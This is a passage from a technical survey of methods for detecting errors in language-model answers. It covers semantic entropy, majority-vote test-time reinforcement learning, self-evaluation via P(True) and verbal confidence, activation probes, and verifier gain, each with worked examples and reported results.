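Manakul and colleagues checked 1,908 sentences from 238 biographies by hand and found errors in 73% of them. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged sentences are really false as the threshold for flagging changes. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, against 73.0 for random scores and at most 87.5 for methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Agreement between samples was a good substitute for a source, though not as good as the source itself. Scores for whole biographies had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements when the method used 20 samples, and 0.86 when it used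 the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead.

Semantic entropy turns disagreement into a single number for a question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the calculation, which begins by sampling several answers. A language model or classifier then puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. "3 July" and "the third of July" belong together. "Born in Queens" implies "born in New York City", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict test separates those two even though they don't conflict. The last step adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy:

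$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$. Suppose four equally weighted samples are "3 July", "July 3", "the third of July" and "15 June". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Grouping by meaning gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56. If all four had meant 3 July, the entropy would be 0. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai had three different meanings, so their entropy is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, the maximum for three samples, and a warning based on it would have been correct.

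Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. They intend it to work on new questions whose answers people may not know. Later tests support it for this kind of error. On science questions, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong answers that varied, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Althoubi's experiments, which mostly used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the entropy of eight final answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model.

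### When every sample makes the same mistake

Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on what they call self-consistent errors, where the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 further samples have the same meaning. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This drop follows from the definition, since these errors always have zero entropy, while some right answers have higher entropy because a few of their samples differ in meaning.

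Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, although varying errors did. Methods that don't compare samples, including the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, also had more trouble detecting self-consistent errors than varying ones. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods pick up consistency rather than correctness.

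*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less often, but its accuracy was about the same. In a smaller test on 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. The true error rates may be somewhat lower, because a few GPQA questions seem to have ambiguous or wrong answer keys.

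Some of this agreement has little to do with the science, because a preference for an option's position can also make samples agree. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with only 48 questions. Both GPT models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained.

Another remedy is to compare answers from different models, but the evidence seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues report that errors rarely overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, compared with about five expected by chance.

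These figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and their models wrote free answers. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each model had only three wrong options to choose from. A second model will therefore often expose a mistake that the first one repeats, but when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question, they may well agree.

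### Majority votes as a training reward

A majority vote provides a label without an answer key, so developers can also train a model on it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer. For each question, the model generates 64 responses, and the most common answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely by comparing each response's reward with those of the others for the same question, as DeepSeek-R1's training did.

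Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% without giving it any correct answers. Training can also take a model past the accuracy of its original votes, because a better model produces better labels in the next round. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on single responses ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its majority vote before training.

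The method worked less well on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, and its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level but by only 17 on the hardest. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Zuo and colleagues explain how training can succeed with poor labels. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0, which the paper calls a "lucky hit".

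This explanation leaves out that most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces only wrong answers. Suppose all ten responses to a question are wrong, two of them say 12, and the other eight each give a different answer. The label is 12, so eight of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two responses that say 12.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on majority votes can reinforce errors over time. When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Right answers in the minority receive no reward and become rarer. The model can therefore improve on questions where its first majority was right while it repeats its mistakes more consistently on the others. Training also removes disagreement as a warning sign, because the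 samples become unanimous in both cases.

Their variant, T³RL, adds a check before the vote. A language model turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response counts for more than one vote. Suppose four responses say that 17 × 24 is 398 and two say 408. A plain vote would make 398 the label. If only the two responses with 408 pass the check and each counts as five votes, 408 wins ten to four.

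| Model and test | Before training | TTRL | T³RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-1.5B, logic puzzles | 52.1% | 48.6% | 78.5% |

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 of Liao and colleagues' mathematics comparisons, though often by a small margin. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a five-point difference is one or two problems. Qwen3-4B probably started at 0% because its answers exceeded the 2,560-token limit. If so, part of its gain came from learning to write shorter answers.

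The contrast is clearest on the logic puzzles, which have two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. Training on majority votes made the model worse, while T³RL, using a logic solver instead of Python, improved it by 26 points.

T³RL's check is only partly external, because a language model still writes the program and gives the verdict. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept half its improvement over TTRL when the verifier judged responses without running code. The verifier also made mistakes, and discarding every response that failed the check worked worse than giving extra votes to those that passed. With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

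The size of a majority is informative, but plain TTRL ignores it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote reduces all responses to one answer, so 33 votes out of 64 produce the same label as 64 out of 64.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of wrong labels. The first is sampling error, where a small set of samples misses the model's most common answer. More samples or more cautious training can address this. The second is that the most common answer may itself be wrong, and they conclude that in general nobody can identify this error without outside supervision. Their method therefore targets only sampling error, and it matched or beat the best earlier version of TTRL in 24 of 30 settings.

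### Agreement on unfamiliar questions

When a question is new to a model, its sampled answers may disagree. That disagreement is a useful warning, and a vote among the answers may still recover the right one. Wang, Wei and colleagues ran a small test of this in 2022, using prompts that showed how to join the last letters of two words and questions that required joining four. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.8%, while LaMDA-137B stayed at 8.2% and UL2-20B at 0%. In this test, voting helped only the model that already answered most of the questions correctly without it.

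The samples may also agree on the answer to a more familiar question. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and a contestant who switches doors wins two thirds of the time. If the host instead opens a door at random and it happens to be a losing one, switching wins only half the time. A model trained on many discussions of the original puzzle may answer "two thirds" to this version as well, in every sample.

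Agreement between answers is stronger evidence that they are correct when wrong answers are less likely to match. Two random wrong answers to a multiplication problem with a forty-digit product will almost never match, so agreement is strong evidence unless the model makes the same error each time. On a four-option question, two random wrong answers match a third of the time.

Agreement between answers, like a verifier's precision, becomes weaker evidence of correctness as questions get harder. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar questions, and its samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. A unanimous answer is then right about 99% of the time. If the model is right on only 30% of a new set of questions and nothing else changes, that figure falls to 77%. If its samples are also unanimous on 40% of the questions it gets wrong, because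 the new questions resemble old ones, the figure falls to 46%.

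## Self-evaluation and whether confidence tracks correctness

Sampling a question many times is expensive, and the samples may all repeat the same mistake. Self-evaluation, unlike semantic entropy, needs only one answer. Suppose a model answers 408 to 17 × 24. Researchers have five main ways to get a probability that this is right:

- *Token probabilities*: they read off the probability the model gave to "408" when it wrote the answer.
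- *P(True)*: they ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "True".
- *P(IK)*, short for "I know": they train the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly.
- *Stated confidence*, also called verbal confidence: they ask the model to write a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".
- *Probes*: they train a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

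### P(True) and P(IK)

Token probabilities depend on wording. A model that is 90% confident in one answer might split that probability between two phrasings, giving "Washington" 0.5 and "George Washington" 0.4. Lettered options avoid the problem because each answer is a single token. Using this format, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration got worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. A model trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

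P(True) extends the method to answers the model has written itself. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 0.5 for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and word problems than for short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

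For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a separate output to the network and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then tested the predictor on other kinds of tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from those it didn't.

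| Test | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability to rank questions carried over to every new task, though weakly to three of the four, but calibration often didn't. The predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on story completion it gave low values to nearly everything. On GSM8K, which neither training set included, it was underconfident, while the predictor with broader training was overconfident. A user with a new kind of question therefore couldn't correct the values by shifting them all in one direction.

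P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model.

### Is stated confidence only more text?

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so users often have to ask the model to state its confidence in words. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, object that the reply is only more generated text. They argue that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example by using questions with known answers to adjust its stated confidence.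 All three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that builds the alternative kind of model the paper recommends.

A model's stated confidence can depend on a real calculation, just as the text of its answer to 17 × 24 can. How the model produces that confidence matters. It might guess a number when someone asks for one, restate its token probabilities, or evaluate the answer separately.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, where they work. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and finally a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention lets the token draw on earlier tokens but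 never on later ones. At the line break, Gemma has therefore processed the answer but not the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed without being requested.

The researchers first used *steering*. They took the difference between the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it to the activation of a single token. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the colon just before the answer, from which Gemma produces the answer's first token.

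The next experiment, *patching*, tested whether the line break holds enough information to restore a lost rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values so that Gemma could no longer assess its answer, and confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original activation at one position. Doing this at the line break restored part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Doing it at the final colon restored nearly all of the confidence in late layers, as expected, since Gemma computes the rating directly from that position. Doing it at the token after the line break restored nothing.

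But the line break might store the content of the answer, which later layers use to compute a confidence. The researchers tested this explanation with a *swap*, copying the line break's activation from a question with a low rating into a question with a high rating. The high rating fell. Copying in the other direction raised a low rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings caused some disruption, but not these shifts. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so the swap transferred a confidence signal.

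Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mainly in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, mainly in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the line break collects information from the answer and the colon later retrieves it.

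The blocking didn't disrupt most ratings, so this can't be the only route. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct path from line break to colon had no effect, probably because the signal also travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call the stored signal the dominant mechanism and allow that there may be others. They found the same general pattern with mathematics and exam questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

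The stored signal also contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. This is good evidence against the claim that a model only imitates the way people talk about confidence, but it doesn't show that the confidence is accurate. Gemma's ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75.

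### Models act on their confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal confidence signal affects its decision to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. When they repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

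To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Most of this change occurred because steering towards high confidence moved probability from the option to abstain to the real answers. The rule that turned confidence into a decision changed less.

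By the same figures, the decision to abstain had little to do with being right. When steering made Gemma answer 93% of the questions instead of 33.5%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. GPT-4o got 36.3% of its first-round answers wrong and then abstained on 56.6% of the questions, enough to withhold every wrong answer, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

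GPT-4o also followed instructions about confidence loosely. Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for token probabilities. This is odd, because stated confidence was a worse guide to correctness than token probabilities were. It seemed to contain information that mattered for the decision to abstain but had little to do with whether the answer was right.

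### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this directly. A model answers a question and states its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or replies "I don't know". The stated confidence can then serve as a predictor of two things, the later decision and the correctness of the answer. Kumaran measured the difference:

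$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The average difference across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format was 0.16 in favour of the decision. Calibrated token probabilities showed no reliable difference.

Confidence can predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, even if it is just an imperfect estimate of being right. A positive difference between the two AUROCs therefore doesn't by itself mean that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives six answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and commits to those above 0.5. Confidence then predicts the decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 are right, the right answer has the higher confidence in six of the nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer,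 which gives an AUROC of 0.67 and a difference of 0.33.

To rule out the possibility that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran removed the part of it that calibrated token probabilities could predict. If that explanation were right, the remainder should be mostly noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness. In four models without long reasoning, tested on two datasets, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

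This suggests that the extra information in Gemma 3's stated confidence, beyond the token probabilities, may mostly concern whether the model will stand by its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. This conclusion assumes that token probabilities are a good proxy for the model's evidence about correctness. The assumption is less safe for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and barely shows in the final token. In four of the seven comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence was a better guide to correctness than token probabilities. Even so, in 15 of 16 tests of these models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

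Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Kumaran trained one probe to predict the model's later decision and another to predict correctness, using activations from just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining. The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe 0.66, and the two relied on almost perpendicular directions in activation space. Just before the answer, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the readiness to commit formed after the model had answered.

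Stated confidence still predicts correctness somewhat, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77 across the tests. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably confident or cautious without tying this closely to whether they are right, but the experiments don't test that explanation. When a model says it is 95% sure, that may be better evidence that it will repeat its answer than that the answer is true.

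### Small models auditing their own answers

A second look at an answer costs extra computation, so it should beat the token probabilities that the model has already produced. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made this comparison on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For each option, Phalod added up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

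$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j \mid q, t_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $t_1$ to $t_L$ are the option's tokens. Dividing by the length $L$ gives an average, which doesn't penalise long options. The option with the highest average became the model's answer, and the same model then judged it by P(True). The table shows AUROCs for some of the models, with the audit's default wording. The column for summed probabilities evaluates the options with the highest sums, which sometimes differed from those with the highest averages.

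| Model and test | Accuracy | Average token probability | Summed token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
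| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Auditing helped Qwen-7B a great deal on ARC-Challenge. If a user accepted an error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions when P(True) decided which answers to keep, compared with 33% for summed probabilities and 1% for averages. On TruthfulQA, however, it could answer only 0.3% with P(True), compared with 12% for summed probabilities. Also on TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's audit tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The wording of the audit mattered more on this benchmark too, and rephrasing it changed the smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

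One explanation is that a model auditing its own answers can catch a slip but not a false belief. A model that has learned from its training text that people use only 10% of their brains will probably give that answer and then judge it true. Phalod offers a similar explanation, but only as an interpretation, because the two tests also differ in other ways.

All five models were small (1.1 to 8 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for today's leading models. Two of them scored about 28% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to draw on in an audit. The audit also required an immediate "True" or "False", which may have disadvantaged the DeepSeek model, because it was trained to reason before answering.

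### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe reads the activations directly, so it could in principle find information about correctness that the model never reports. The usual kind is linear:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token and layer, $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on answers already marked as right or wrong. A probe used in new conditions has the same weakness as the model it monitors, because both learned from familiar cases.

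On familiar kinds of task, probes can work well even before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 when predicting from prompt length. The tasks were new to the probe but came from the same collection as those used to fit it.

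Transfer to other datasets is less consistent. The probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025), which uses only the question, was trained on trivia and transferred to other datasets better than the baselines did, except on GSM8K. P(IK) trained on trivia also did poorly on GSM8K in 2022, which suggests that signs that a model knows a fact are poor predictors of whether it will get a calculation right.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a geometric explanation in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a direction in activation space by taking the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. In two of the models, the directions for ARC-Challenge, high-school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular. The ARC-Challenge direction helped to pick right answers in related exam subjects but not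 on TruthfulQA. Perpendicularity can't fully explain the TruthfulQA result, because the biology direction was also nearly perpendicular to the ARC-Challenge direction.

A probe may fail on new data because it relies on activations that happened to go along with right answers in the old data. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, therefore looked for activations that the model actually uses to reach its answer. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. They search for a small part of the activations, described by a matrix $R$, that controls the answer, and test it by copying that part from one question into another:

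$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

If the source question's answer is "yes" and the base question's answer is "no", the copy should change the base answer to "yes". To judge the model's answer to a new question, they use a method they call counterfactual simulation, which copies the new question's controlling part into several questions that the model has answered correctly. If the model then consistently gives the same answer it gave to the new question, it probably used its usual procedure, and they count that answer as likely to be right.

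On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe was a better predictor than counterfactual simulation, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tests. However, the alterations were fairly superficial, such as typing errors, another language or a rephrased prompt, and the problems themselves stayed familiar. The method also requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task. They knew little about how it solves MMLU, a test that mixes subjects from algebra to law, and there the method had no clear advantage over token probabilities.

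Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied these ideas to programming. They asked two models to judge programs and then predicted whether each verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe restricted to the controlling part of the activations performed best when the programming language changed. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the verdict's probability, and on average 0.04 higher than that of the best method that ignored causes. For gpt-oss-20b, no method stood out, and none reliably predicted whether a verdict was right when the set of programming problems changed.

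Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between the two sets of problems, but Campos and colleagues found that this was largely because the predictors recognised difficult problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and gets nine right, then writes ten for a hard problem and gets one right. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives all ten programs for each problem the same score, so it can't tell which of them are right.

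## Self-verification of finished answers

In self-verification, a model decides whether to use an answer it has already written, whereas a confidence score leaves that decision to someone else. A verifier is a function $V(x, y)$ that takes a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. A language model acting as the verifier usually writes out its reasoning before concluding "correct" or "incorrect".

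Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, calculate verifier gain from the solver's accuracy and the verifier's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \text{FPR}} - a$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the solver, the model that wrote the answers. The fraction is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero.

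### The same verifier on easier and harder problems

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 540 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 5% of the time, the same verifier accepts 45 right answers and 285 wrong ones, so 14% of accepted answers are right.

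| Solver accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 22 points |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% | 9 points |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | 63% | 3 points |

An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is 3 for this verifier. At 60% accuracy, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5. At 5% accuracy, they rise from 1/19 to 3/19, so most accepted answers are still wrong. To make 90% of accepted answers right at 5% accuracy, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 190. A verifier that works well on familiar problems can therefore become nearly useless on much harder ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

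The verifier's error rates may also get worse. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the gain shrinks to about 3 points even at 60% solver accuracy.

Such a high false positive rate is realistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may have contributed, but nearly all the verifiers had more trouble catching the mistakes of stronger solvers. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, while a strong solver may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

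On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer of the right answers, while their false positive rates showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it rejects a right answer when its own solution is wrong. In the example with 5% solver accuracy, if the true positive rate fell from 90% to 60%, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 14% to under 10%.

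Verifier gain can also overstate how much a verifier helps a solver find right answers. Suppose a solver is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the other half. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones then has a gain of 25 points, but producing more answers doesn't help, because every new answer to a problem is as right or wrong as the last. The gain is still useful to someone who leaves a question unanswered when the verifier rejects the answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid the overstatement by calculating, for each problem separately, the share of accepted answers that are right, and then averaging these shares. Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, having each solver produce up to ten answers until the verifier accepted one. The gain predicted the improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with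 three.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A model that can't reliably solve a kind of problem may still be able to recognise a solution, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku may require trying many combinations of digits, but checking a completed one only requires seeing whether every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that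 meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

Terence Tao, another mathematician, gives the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Checking it takes two calculations. The determinant has to be constant (it is −2), and two different inputs have to give the same output, because then no map can tell which input to restore. The third number in the output, for example, is

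$$2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3$$

For the input (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0. For (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The other two output numbers match as well, so both inputs give (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the map was much harder. Its determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all their coefficients had to be zero. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

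A counterexample is unusually easy to check because it is a single object with a few required properties. A proof in ordinary language is harder to check because it may depend on every line being correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a verifier judged 87.7% of both valid and flawed proofs correctly, and 5% of the proofs it saw were valid, only 27% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

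Models that accepted flawed proofs sometimes repeated the faulty step as if it were sound, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves. Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit in one of their prompts, which asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. They also combined 12 judgements from eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller models therefore had much of the mathematical ability they needed, but didn't reliably use it when given only a general request to check the proof.

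For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as calculating it. Checking can even be harder, since someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment but would need years to find out whether it is healthy. Preparation can make checking easier. Someone who has written good tests for a program can quickly check any new version of it.

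### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A birthday has no internal structure to check, so a model with no source to consult needs the same knowledge to judge "3 July" as to produce it. Partial knowledge may still be enough to recognize the right date, just as a person may fail to recall a name but pick it out of a list.

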